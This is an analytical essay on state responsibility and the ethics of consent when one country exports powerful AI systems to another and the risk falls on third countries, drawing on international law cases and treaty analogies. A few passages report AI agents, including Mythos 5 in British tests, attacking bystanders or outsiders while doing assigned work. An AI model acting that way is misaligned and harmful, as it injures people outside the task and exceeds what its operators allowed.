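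Climate change raised the same difficulty. Several states argued that the duty of prevention did not fit it because so many countries contribute to the harm and so many suffer it. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of climate change* (2025), an advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly, lists the duty to prevent significant environmental harm among the most directly relevant customary rules. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, a law firm's summary, the judges held unanimously that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole where greenhouse gases are concerned. They also accepted that a state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies.

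A month later the Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, adopted *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025). The resolution covers the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. Because no single state governs these places, a state that learns of a risk to them must take steps to notify all other states. It must also consult in good faith and, if the harm could be serious or irreversible, take precautions before the science is certain. A state outside an AI transfer would want similar duties, but the resolution does not cover harm to hospitals inside C and is not in itself legally binding.

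The importer's consent is even less useful as a defence when the duty breached is one owed to everyone (an obligation *erga omnes*), because B could at most give up its own complaint. Under Article 48 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, even a state that has suffered no injury can demand that the breach of such a duty stop and that the victims receive reparation. So if the attack hit C, state D could complain on C's behalf. Lawyers still disagree about much of this, and on 30 July 2026 the Commission added the identification and consequences of such duties to its programme of work.

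The climate opinion and the resolution both deal with the environment, and neither establishes that preventing AI harm is one of these duties. But they show that a duty that began with smoke crossing one border can apply when the possible victims live in every country.

### The exporter's duty

With hosted access, the supplier and often its computers are in A, so A can be the state of origin even though the user is in B. The state of origin is harder to identify when a copy of the model runs in B. The International Law Commission gives priority to the state where an activity takes place, which suggests that B has the main duty once the copy arrives. A's duty would then cover its decision to allow the export. The Basel Convention expressly bars an exporting state from transferring its duty of sound management to the importer, but general international law has no equally clear provision for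 exports.

The case of the *Alabama* is an old precedent for holding an exporting state to account. In 1862, during the American Civil War, a shipyard near Liverpool built the ship for the Confederacy, the southern states that were trying to leave the Union. It sailed before British officials acted, and destroyed dozens of American merchant vessels. Britain was in A's position, the Confederacy in B's and the United States in C's, and the Confederacy's wish to have the ship was no defence for Britain.

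Britain told the tribunal that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend its laws if they were too weak, and in 1872 it awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other ships. The parallel isn't exact, because the award concerned neutrality in wartime and the two governments had agreed beforehand on the rules the tribunal would apply. But it suggests that A can't defend itself simply by saying that its law didn't cover the sale. If a hosted model had caused a disaster abroad before June 2026, when the United States began to treat such access as an export, the gap in its rules would have been a weak defence.

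A company's conduct is not automatically its government's, so A is not responsible for an attack merely because the supplier is based there. C has to identify something A's officials did or failed to do, which is easier when A has a licensing system. When Howard Lutnick imposed controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and then lifted them, he acted for the United States, and a third state could have asked what he had done about the risk to others.

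### The importer's duty

B must take care over what people do on its territory. How much care a poorer state owes was disputed while the Commission was drafting the prevention articles. Pemmaraju describes the concern of developing countries after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where gas escaped from a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. These countries often could not discover or manage the risks of such plants. A 1989 draft limited the duty to a state that "knew or had means of knowing" of the danger. A later version presumed that the state knew unless there was evidence to the contrary, which did not satisfy the developing countries.

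Under the final articles, the test is what a properly informed observer would have recognised. The standard takes account of a state's resources, but every government is expected to show some vigilance. With hosted AI, B's officials can investigate a suspect, but normally only the supplier can see what the suspect asked the model to do. If B asks for its own copy of the model, it takes on more of the supervision, so a shortage of trained staff is a reason not to ask.

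The consent procedure is meant to protect B, but B's signed consent may also give C some of the best evidence it could use against both A and B. A government that has read a detailed account of the dangers and agreed to accept them can't easily claim later that it didn't know about them. The same document shows what A knew when it approved the transfer.

### Helping another state do wrong

The danger may also come from B's government. If B's intelligence service used the system to disable hospitals in C, B would be responsible for the attack, and C might accuse A of helping. Under Article 16 of the Commission's articles on responsibility, a state is responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful if the aiding state had committed it. A could not defend itself by showing that B wanted the help.

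This is hard to prove under the International Law Commission's commentary. A's officials must have intended their help to make the wrongful act easier. A state that provides aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it. The help must contribute significantly to the act, though it need not be essential. If the attack would clearly have happened anyway, A does not have to compensate C for the attack itself.

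In 1984 Iran accused Britain of supplying Iraq with financial and military aid, including chemical weapons that Iraq used against Iranian troops. Britain denied having such weapons or supplying them. An AI supplier's government would have an easier defence, since it could admit the transfer and say it had expected B to use the system to protect its banks. That defence would be much weaker if A renewed B's access after learning of a first attack.

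Article 16 also requires a wrongful act by a state. The criminals in the opening example are not B's agents, so helping them does not meet this requirement. C could argue that B wrongfully failed to control them, but it would then have to show that A meant to help B neglect its duty, which is far-fetched. For ordinary crime, C is better off relying on A's own duty of prevention.

### Does existing law already require states to regulate dangerous AI?

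Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They begin with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a threat of irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment. They derive the duty to act from human rights law, which requires governments to protect the right to life against threats from others as well as to refrain from killing.

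This argument has the advantage of not requiring a precise measure of the risk. The authors accept that experts disagree about how likely extinction is, but think a non-zero chance of it is enough to require regulation. However, they also acknowledge that the exact legal content of the precautionary principle is still disputed. A duty to regulate also leaves open whether A must refuse a particular transfer or only test the model and keep a record of its users.

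The right to life also gives C less help when the harm falls only on people outside A. A would have to guard against extinction even if it owed foreigners nothing, because extinction would kill A's own people. But an attack on C's hospitals might harm nobody in A, so C would have to show that A's human rights duties extend to people abroad whom A does not govern. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that they can, if a state's activities affect those people's lives directly and foreseeably, but the United States rejects that interpretation.

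Just Security reaches a similar duty by different reasoning. It suggests that due diligence "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory. The duty would protect private companies and individuals abroad as well as governments, and would cover malfunctions as well as misuse. On this view, A would owe C care even without a threat of extinction.

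It is unclear whether the duty of prevention extends that far. The Commission limited its prevention articles to harm that results from an activity's "physical consequences", mainly to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy. Its commentary gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile will explode, because that danger comes from the material itself, but not the risk that somebody will use the weapons in a war.

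A criminal who uses an AI system to attack a hospital is more like the soldier who fires the weapon, so the articles would probably not apply under the Commission's approach. A system that attacks a bystander while doing its assigned work, as Mythos 5 did in the British tests, is more like the explosion. Even then, the articles apply only if the activity itself has a physical quality, and running software may not have one in the sense the Commission meant. Handling dangerous germs in a laboratory in B clearly does, but A might have contributed only a chatbot's advice to an accident there.

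C might do better with the older principle from the Corfu Channel case, which protects the "rights of other States" in general, not only against pollution. But it applies only if the state knows what is happening on its territory. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how governments have adapted the principle to computer networks. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online. Under a second report, from 2021, a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of such an act or has received notice of it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable steps to stop the act, but need not monitor everything on its networks.

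The expert groups called this a voluntary norm. Some governments consider it binding law and others don't. Even if it is binding, it mostly helps C once an attack is under way, but C wants A and B to assess the danger before the transfer. It may also give C little protection against private criminals, because "internationally wrongful acts" are normally the acts of states.

The International Law Commission is now studying due diligence as a separate topic, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, submitted a first report in 2026. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asks whether "the Court" has opened the door to a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states. The alternative is that due diligence is only a measure of how carefully a state must carry out some other duty. If there is a general duty, C could rely on it for an AI attack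 without having to compare the attack to smoke or floodwater; otherwise, C must first find another rule that covers AI. C shouldn't expect a quick answer, since a Commission member's response to the report counts the subject among the most complex in contemporary international law (Oyarzábal, 2026, *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*).

### Proving the case and finding a court

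Just Security also doubts whether states will be responsible for what AI agents do, because responsibility usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and agents can be unpredictable. That defence has weakened since July 2026, as developers and the British government have published detailed accounts of agents attacking outsiders during tests. A state that now allowed someone to run Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and an open internet connection could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable, though it could still make that argument about a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

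C must then connect its injury to A's or B's lack of care. If the attacker could have done the same with a freely available model, A will argue that refusing the transfer would not have prevented the injury. The connection may be easier to trace for hosted access than for greenhouse gases, because the supplier's records can show which commands the system ran and when. But those records belong to a company in A, and C may be unable to obtain them.

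Even with good evidence, C may have no court to go to. The International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its authority. The United States, where most of the leading suppliers are based, withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. C would therefore need A's consent to sue it there.

A claim that A aided B faces another obstacle, because the Court will not rule on A's responsibility if it would first have to decide whether B, which is absent and has not agreed to the case, broke the law. Lawyers call this the Monetary Gold principle, after a 1954 case. It applies less readily to a claim that A failed in its own duty of care, so C has another reason to prefer that claim.

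Outside court, C can protest or take countermeasures, temporarily suspending some of its own obligations towards the responsible state. Under the United Nations text, C must normally first call on that state to comply and offer to negotiate, and the countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury. Countermeasures are of little use to a small country whose hospitals and banks depend on A's technology. C could also try to persuade the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on AI, as a group of states led by Vanuatu did on climate change. A and B could not veto the request, but the Court's opinion would not bind them.

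## Can a recipient's consent justify a risk to outsiders?

Even if no court will rule against A or B, people in C can ask whether the two governments wronged them. A and B will cite B's consent, and consent often makes a moral difference. *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (2012), a philosophical chapter, notes that consent distinguishes employment from servitude, and surgery from assault with a deadly weapon.

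 The same cut with the same knife can be a treatment or a crime, depending on whether the patient agreed to it.

### Consent as a waiver

A patient has a claim against her surgeon, meaning that the surgeon owes it to her not to cut her. When she consents, she gives up that claim for this surgeon and this operation. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, describes consent as giving the other person a "privilege", but only with regard to the person who consents. In one of Thomson's examples, someone tells a would-be assassin that, as far as they are concerned, he is free to kill the President. The speaker may have given up a complaint of their own, but the President still has his claim not to be killed.

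The same limit applies when B agrees to import an AI system. B can waive its own complaints against A, but not C's. People can authorise others to act for them, as clients do when they let lawyers settle their cases, but nobody in C has authorised B's ministers to act for them.

This reasoning assumes that people have a claim against risk as well as against harm, which Thomson doubted. Suppose a man clearing his land throws a log onto a public road, and a walker sees it in time to avoid it. If every risk infringes a claim, the man has also wronged somebody in Hong Kong who might have changed plans, flown in and tripped over the log. Counting only high risks doesn't solve the problem, because the walker might have bruised a knee, broken an arm or died, so there is no single harm whose probability one could compare with a limit.

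Thomson nevertheless thought it wrong to play Russian roulette on someone, even if the gun doesn't fire. She argued that the player imposes a high risk without a good enough reason, which can be wrong whether or not the victim has a claim.

B's consent doesn't justify the risk to C, whether or not C's people have a claim against it. If they have a claim, B can't waive it for them. If they don't, A and B still need a good enough reason to endanger them. The benefits to B might be such a reason, but they would be just as large if B had not consented.

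### Whom a government can speak for

Most of B's own citizens haven't agreed to the transfer either. MacLean (1982) argues in *Risk and Consent* that consent is the most promising way to justify a central decision that puts people at risk, but that nobody can get actual consent from very large numbers of people. MacLean therefore asks what a reasonable person would agree to, and describes three models of consent, each of which can justify more decisions than the last but is more controversial.

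According to Thomson, a government has power over its citizens' rights because they have had a voice in how it governs. The government must be legitimate, and the particular decision must be morally permissible, though not necessarily the best available. If B's elected ministers make a reasonable mistake about an AI system, a citizen who voted against them may still have to accept the decision. That citizen can also question the ministers, help remove them and share in whatever the country gains.

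Even within its own borders, a government has limited power to waive people's claims. Thomson imagines a legislature that forbids Black and white people to walk hand in hand in public, and concludes that the law would not take away their moral freedom to do so. By the same reasoning, a government that imports an AI system to hunt down a minority can't waive that minority's claims.

In *Autonomy of Nations and Indigenous Peoples and the Environmental Release*, Meghani considers a British organisation that wants to release insects with gene drives in Brazil. In Meghani's view, Brazil's permission would not be enough, and Britain must also make sure that the indigenous peoples who could be affected have freely agreed, including any that Brazil refuses to recognise.

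People in C can't vote in B or dismiss its ministers, and B owes them no share of the gains. Meghani therefore argues that a country responsible for a release keeps its duty to nations that haven't consented, even if others have. Meghani builds on work by the legal scholar Peck, who held that unwanted genetically modified seed violates a nation's self-determination even when very little of it arrives. Peck's standard would be hard to apply to every hazard, because countries constantly create small risks for one another.

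### If everyone had a veto

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights would itself violate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that the answer can't be "any probability at all", because a complete ban on such risks would make social life impossible. Even driving through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die.

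If everyone exposed to a risk had to consent to it, anyone could block ordinary activities. Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that you could veto your neighbour's driving, and your neighbour could veto your coal fire, until everybody lived in "a society of stalemates". The same problem arises between states. A hospital that prescribes antibiotics slightly increases the chance that resistant bacteria will reach other countries, and no health ministry could ask every country for consent. A defender of bilateral consent can therefore say that asking only the recipient is at least workable.

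One solution is to require consent only above a certain level of risk. Nozick objected that a tradition of rights that forbids stealing even a penny has no principled way to set that level. Another solution is to allow small risks but make people compensate those they expose. Doody, in *Chance, consent, and COVID-19*, replies that anyone leaving the house would then owe something to an enormous number of people who were not harmed. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, finds serious practical problems with both solutions. Holm concludes that the difficulty seems fatal to a right against risk unless there is a good account of the threshold.

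A threshold for each person's risk would also miss risks that are small for each person but spread across many people. Doody imagines someone with COVID-19 in March 2020 who can stay at home and expose a few flatmates to a high risk, or take several buses to a remote cabin and expose many strangers to a low one. If only high individual risks count, the person should take the buses, even when that makes serious harm to somebody more likely. An AI transfer that might cause a global catastrophe similarly exposes many people to a small risk, in this case everyone alive.

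The threat of paralysis shows that some risks must be permissible without the consent of everyone they fall on, but it doesn't give B's consent special weight. If a risk is too small to require anyone's consent, A didn't need to ask B about it either. If it is large enough to require consent, A can ask C's government as easily as B's, though asking every government in the world would be harder.

### Risks that run both ways

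People put up with many everyday risks because they impose similar ones themselves. The legal scholar George Fletcher built a theory of accident law on this idea in a 1972 article, *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other anything just for driving. A pilot whose plane falls on a house has exposed the homeowner to a danger that the homeowner never posed to the pilot, and should pay for the damage.

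Doody uses a similar idea to explain two cases from an earlier essay by Thomson. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can't complain about losing, but someone who is mugged while walking home by a dark street can complain, even if they knew the danger. Doody suggests that gamblers accept risks from people they also put at risk, whereas the walker was no threat to the muggers.

States with large AI industries may be in the same position towards one another as the gamblers. If companies in A and D both supply powerful systems abroad, each country endangers the other, and neither can easily object to a practice it follows itself. This reasoning doesn't extend to C, which has no such industry and imposes no comparable risk on A or D. Doody makes the same point about drinkers who go to a bar during a pandemic. They may all have waived their claims against each other, but the nurses who will have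 to treat them have not.

Exchanging risks isn't always fair or sensible, either. Two neighbours who both buy a dangerous system out of fear of each other can both end up worse off. Hansson deals with this by asking whether the people at risk benefit. He starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, then looks for the conditions that override it.

Requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would stop nearly all traffic, because a stranger's car journey doesn't benefit you. Letting people exchange only risks of the same kind would permit driving, but not much industry. You may live beside a factory whose product you never use, while people beside a distant factory bear the risks of making something you do use. Hansson therefore considers the whole system of risks and benefits. He also requires the system to be fair, because it might otherwise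 give one class safe jobs and another class dangerous ones, and leave the second only slightly better off than it would be outside society. In his final version, a risk is acceptable only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage.

A might reply that C already belongs to such a system. C's people use medicines, aircraft and software that other countries developed at some risk to them, so they can't demand a separate benefit from every AI transfer. This is a good reply, but A would also have to show that C gains from the arrangement as a whole and gets a fair share of the benefits. If the best defensive tools go to a small group of trusted partners while attackers can strike anywhere, C's position is closer to that of the class with the dangerous jobs.

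### What outsiders would agree to

C might have agreed if anyone had asked. Doctors rely on this kind of hypothetical consent when they treat an unconscious patient. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch defends its moral importance by separating two reasons for caring about consent. One is "nonalienation", roughly that a person's life should fit their own deepest commitments. The other is "sovereignty", having the final say over what happens to them. A good guess about what the patient would want can serve nonalienation, but it doesn't give the patient the final say.

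Unlike the patient, C's government can be asked whether it consents. If A could have asked and didn't, being confident that C would have agreed is a weak excuse. The claim that C would agree also requires evidence that C benefits from the transfer, and in many transfers it may gain nothing.

Another kind of hypothetical consent leaves out what C actually wants and considers what rules people would choose for the world if they didn't know which country they would live in. John Rawls thought these people would make the worst position in society as good as possible. John Harsanyi assumed they would have an equal chance of being anyone, and would therefore choose the highest average welfare. Applied to AI, Harsanyi's reasoning favours a transfer with large benefits and a very small risk. Rawls's reasoning favours whoever would be worst off, who might be a victim in C or a patient in B who dies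 without the system. Hansson objects that the rule for handling uncertainty then determines the verdict, and the imagined agreement adds little.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) instead sets out a contractualist test, under which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares people's objections one at a time, so a million people in B who each save a few minutes a day can't together outweigh one person in C who loses a leg.

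Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by the harms people eventually suffer or by the chances each person faces beforehand. In 1998 Scanlon did not discount an objection merely because the harm was unlikely. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends judging by the chances. He imagines a million children threatened by a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children would die with the second vaccine, but it is the better bet for each child, so Frick thinks we can justify it to every one of them.

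Frick doesn't allow every gamble that is good for everyone beforehand. If a society drew lots to choose people for lethal medical experiments, each citizen's chance of living longer might go up. But researchers would later have to kill a particular person who could object, and they couldn't answer that objection by pointing to the earlier lottery. Similarly, an AI supplier that learns a user in B is inside the network of a hospital in C can't justify leaving the account open by saying that the original risk was low.

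### Giving outsiders a say

Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) is about who should decide, rather than what outsiders would accept. Supporters of democracy often say that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Goodin points out that we can't tell whom a decision affects until somebody has made it. If A and B vote on a transfer that would affect C, it seems C was entitled to vote only if they approve it. Goodin avoids this circularity by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect.

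Goodin accepted that this principle would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. A farmer in Peru would get a vote on Belgium's hospital budget, because Belgium might spend the money on something that changed the price of potatoes. Goodin thought the principle might support a world government, and suggested fallbacks such as making states compensate the outsiders they harm. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be in proportion to their stake in it, which would give the farmer almost no say in the Belgian budget.

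The objection is weaker against a vote on the risk of global catastrophe, because everyone has a serious stake in it. But a vote would not give any single country a veto. The rest of the world could outvote C and accept the danger, or outvote B and deny it a system that would save many lives there. Meghani's requirement that each nation consent would protect C better, but applying it to every state that an AI system might harm would bring back the stalemate.

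### A medical system for 50 million people

A single case makes the differences between these views easier to see. Suppose B has 50 million people, and an AI system would help its clinics save 20,000 of them over five years. Over the same period, the transfer would add a small chance that someone uses the system to create a pathogen that kills a tenth of the world's 8 billion people. Outsiders would get no benefit from the transfer.

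| | Added chance of 1 in 1 million | Added chance of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved in B | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected deaths worldwide | 800 | 80,000 |
| Average chance that the system saves a given person in B | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Added risk of death for each outsider | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |

Someone who weighs total benefits against total risks would approve the transfer at the lower risk and reject it at the higher one. B would want the transfer in both cases, since even at the higher risk it expects to lose only 500 of its own people.

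At the higher risk, a person in B has a 1 in 2,500 chance of being saved by the transfer, which is 40 times the risk to any one outsider. If we compare individuals' chances and look only at this transfer, the person in B has a stronger objection to blocking it than any outsider has to allowing it. Yet the transfer would be expected to kill four times as many people as it saved because, as in the bus journey example, it imposes a small risk on each of a vast number of people.

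Scanlon's test applies to general principles, however, so we should ask what would happen if any state could accept such a system. Suppose 100 states of B's size did so, each adding an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1%, and everyone's added risk of death would be about 1 in 1,000. This risk is larger than the 1 in 2,500 chance of being saved, so even people in the importing states would have reason to reject the principle.

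If each transfer added only a 1 in 1 million chance, the total risk of death would be about 1 in 100,000 for each person, and 5 billion people would have the much larger chance of being saved. A contractualist might accept that. But the 3 billion people left out could still ask for a principle that allowed the transfers only if those people received something too.

Hansson's rule supports their demand. At the lower risk, outsiders would break even on average if the system saved about 800 lives outside B. That is 4% of the number it saves in B, so A and B would have little excuse for sharing nothing. At the higher risk, the system would have to save about 80,000 lives outside B, which may be impossible. Breaking even wouldn't be enough at either risk, because Hansson's rule requires the arrangement to leave outsiders better off and treat them fairly.

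Fletcher's theory would make A and B liable for the damage, because the outsiders impose no similar risk on them. Liability works when a plane falls on a house, but no government could pay for a catastrophe that killed 800 million people, and the dead could not receive the money. Real compensation would have to come beforehand, for instance as medical services or stocks of protective equipment. Goodin would object to A and B deciding alone at either level of risk, though voters might well approve the smaller risk.

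Some people who would weigh totals for ordinary hazards would refuse to do so here. Hansson notes that choosing the lowest expected number of deaths works well for road safety because good and bad luck even out over many accidents. Luck would not even out in this way for a nuclear war or for this pathogen. The probabilities in the table might also be wrong, and if B had its own copy of the system, a better estimate might come too late to help anyone.

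Although these views disagree, none treats B's consent as a justification for the risk to C. They rely instead on the lives saved in B, the risks elsewhere, how A and B share the benefits, or the outsiders' own votes. B's consent may be necessary for other reasons, but it changes none of these factors.

### When the importer is poor

The case for B is stronger if B is poor. Rich countries burned coal for two centuries without asking other countries, and a rule requiring C's permission could let a rich C hold back a poor B. Under Article 1 of the two main UN human rights covenants, which Meghani cites, all peoples "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development".

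People who would die without the system have a serious objection to withholding it, and many ethical views give extra weight to helping those who have least. But C's people have the right to self-determination too, and C may be poorer than B. B's poverty is also a reason for richer countries to help it safely. For example, A could offer B a hosted medical service that refuses questions about pathogens, instead of an unrestricted copy of the system. If C is rich and wants B to choose the safer service, it is fair to ask C to help pay for it.

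If no safer alternative exists, saving lives in B may justify a larger risk to outsiders than making advertising cheaper would. But B's need justifies the risk, and that need would be the same if B had not consented.

B's need may also weaken its consent as a waiver of its own complaints. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, notes that people tend to choose individual risks, such as eating fatty food, more freely than they accept risks to a whole society, such as a gas plant. Shrader-Frechette's earlier book, *Risk and Rationality* (1991), discusses companies that move hazards to poor countries. People with little education and few other ways to earn a living often can't give free and informed consent, so the company can't rely on their acceptance alone.

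Scholars have a similar debate about dangerous jobs. Hughes (2018), in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*, reports that most want employers to disclose the risks. Some think a worker's informed consent is then enough, while others also require fair hazard pay. Doody gives the example of a woman who works in a bar during the pandemic because she would otherwise lose her job. She knows the danger and nobody forces her to go, but she is there less voluntarily than the customers.

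Thomson's test is whether the party receiving the consent is at fault for the other party's lack of alternatives. Country A can rely on country B's agreement if A had no part in making B poor, but not if A threatened to cut off food aid unless B bought the system. In Meghani's view, deceit and bribery also undermine consent, as they do in law.

The test lets poor countries make binding agreements. If desperate need always invalidated consent, nobody could rely on an agreement to sell B the medicines it needed most. But the test is too lenient on its own, because A could exploit a famine it didn't cause by charging an extortionate price or leaving out costly safeguards. B's consent might then be valid but the terms unfair, much as a miner can freely accept a job that pays too little for the danger.

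The officials who sign may also not be in need themselves, and other people may have to live with the danger, as with the waste offered to Sierra Leone. A government desperate for medicine will accept dangers that a richer one would refuse, so its agreement gives C very little assurance that the system is safe.

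## Which treaties limit what an importing state can consent to?

Negotiators of several treaties faced buyers who wanted something dangerous to people elsewhere, and they did not let the buyer's consent decide the matter. Some of these treaties prohibit any export without consent and prohibit some exports even with it. Others have no consent procedure and restrict the hazard directly. Under the Rotterdam Convention, by contrast, an importing state may accept any listed chemical.

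Mehri objects that export bans are paternalistic. That objection applies to a limit that protects the people of an importing state, B, from their own government's decision. It is much weaker against a limit that protects people in another country, C, because B was never entitled to accept the danger for them.

### Pollutants that reach the Arctic

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers persistent organic pollutants, long-lasting chemicals that can contaminate food far from where they were used. Its preamble, in InforMEA's text, describes Arctic indigenous communities as particularly at risk because the chemicals become more concentrated up the food chain and contaminate traditional foods. A state further south may have been fully informed when it agreed to import a pesticide, but its consent did not protect an Arctic family that eats contaminated seal meat.

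Members of the Stockholm Convention must stop producing and using the chemicals in Annex A, apart from specific exemptions, and must restrict those in Annex B to permitted purposes. A member may export a listed chemical only for environmentally sound disposal or to a state that may still use it. An importing state outside the treaty must certify every year what it will use the chemical for and commit to minimising releases. Taoufiq-Cailliau notes that the Convention has no prior informed consent procedure of its own.

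Suppose B wants to go on using a pesticide that the other members have agreed to eliminate. It can register for an exemption only if the members wrote that use into the annex, and the registration normally lapses after five years. B then needs the Conference of the Parties to approve an extension, which can last up to five more years. Once no state is registered for a particular use, no state can register for it again. B therefore has some influence over the rule, but it cannot decide on its own to keep using the pesticide.

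In 2025 governments agreed to eliminate the insecticide chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention, but a few days later they failed to agree to add it to the Rotterdam Convention's consent list. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) mentions a worry that action under Rotterdam could interfere with treaties that were already working. It also reports that producer countries were holding up nearly all the chemicals still awaiting a Rotterdam listing. Argentina and others complained that private certifiers treat a Rotterdam listing as a ban. A consent rule may therefore meet as much resistance as a stricter one.

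The Stockholm ban on chlorpyrifos had 22 exemptions, though, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. At the same meeting, governments reopened a 2023 decision on UV-328, a plastics additive, because the aircraft industry had wrongly told the treaty's experts that it was already switching to alternatives. Nearly 4,000 planes contained the additive. Each had only 8 or 9 grams, but delegates feared that other industries would ask for the same treatment.

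Even so, the treaty has a good record. An evaluation published by the Stockholm Convention (2023) found that levels of the original pollutants in air and in people have fallen or stayed low, and that levels of the newer ones are starting to fall, with a few exceptions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 1 October 2025* (2025) presents such results as proof that the Convention works. This slightly overstates the treaty's effect, because some national restrictions predate it. The evaluators also complained that governments' reports contained too little data.

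### Mercury: consent and a permitted use

Mercury also travels long distances in the air, and it can damage the brains of unborn children. The United Nations' *Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2013) cites mercury's global transport as a key reason for international action. In 2009 governments decided that voluntary measures had not been enough. The treaty they negotiated still requires the importer's consent, but adds limits that the importer cannot waive.

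Suppose a trader in country A wants to sell two tonnes of mercury to country B. Under Article 3(6), A's government must not allow the export without B's written consent. B can consent to this sale, or file a general notification with the treaty's secretariat, with conditions if it likes. It can withdraw the general notification at any time.

A must then check that the mercury will go only to a use the treaty allows B, or into environmentally sound interim storage. A must refuse to export mercury for a new chlorine factory, even if B has signed the consent form, because members may not use mercury to make chlorine in a plant that didn't exist when they joined.

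If B has not joined the treaty, the limits still apply when it buys mercury from a member, because its consent must include a certificate. B must show that it has measures in place to protect health and the environment and to follow the treaty's rules on storage and waste. It must also certify that the mercury will go only to storage or to a use the treaty allows members.

The limits also depend on where the mercury came from. Members may not open new mercury mines, and may run existing ones for no more than 15 years after joining. During that time, the mined mercury may go only into permitted products and manufacturing processes, or to disposal. So A can't sell newly mined mercury to gold miners in B, though it may be able to sell them recycled mercury.

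That last possibility is the treaty's biggest weakness. Small-scale miners mix mercury with crushed ore to collect the gold, then heat the mixture, which releases mercury vapour. This is the largest human source of mercury in the atmosphere. Yet the definition of "use allowed" includes uses consistent with the article on small-scale gold mining, which requires governments only to reduce mercury use and to eliminate it "where feasible". How well a limit on consent protects C depends on which uses the treaty permits. IPEN's *Quick Views on the Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2025), a briefing from a network of campaign groups, proposed removing gold mining from the allowed uses by 2032 and ending the legal mercury trade. Governments did not take up the proposal to ban mercury in gold mining at their November 2025 meeting, which IPEN's *Minamata Convention COP-6* describes as a failure.

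The export rule does stop some sales. The Minamata Convention secretariat's review, *Implementation of decision MC-5/2 on mercury supply sources and trade* (2025), reports that Australia refused to export mercury for gold extraction because the buyer's country, which had not joined the convention, could not provide the certificate. The rest of the review is discouraging. Sixteen members reported neither receiving consent for all their exports nor relying on a general notification, and gave no explanation. The secretariat couldn't tell whether they had exported nothing or had broken the rule.

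Smuggling is a more serious problem. Indonesia's trade statistics showed no mercury imports in recent years, but an official assessment estimated that its gold miners used a significant amount. Some of that mercury may have come from illegal mines in the country. In the Philippines, dental clinics that were permitted to buy mercury were selling it to miners. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), governments have asked for a report on how to deal with members that break the trade rules.

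### Ozone: limits on everyone's total

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. A leaking refrigerator in B adds to the damage over every country, so B's consent to import CFCs could not cover most of the people at risk. The Protocol instead limits how much of these gases each member may produce and consume, and lowers the limits over time.

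Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. If A makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30, its consumption is 90 tonnes, ignoring differences in how harmful the gases are. The 30 tonnes it exports count towards the consumption of the countries that buy them, so B can accept a shipment only if its own consumption stays within its limit. Members must license these imports and exports, so B's officials can refuse a shipment, but a licence does not allow B to exceed its limit.

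Sales to a country outside the treaty could have undone this arrangement. From 1993, the original text therefore barred members from subtracting such exports when calculating their consumption (reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). If A's 30 tonnes went to a non-member, A's consumption would count as 120 tonnes instead of 90. Governments later banned these exports altogether. The present text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the first group of gases from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993.

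Members could still trade with a non-member if a meeting of the members found that the country fully complied with the limits on the gases and had supplied the data to show this.

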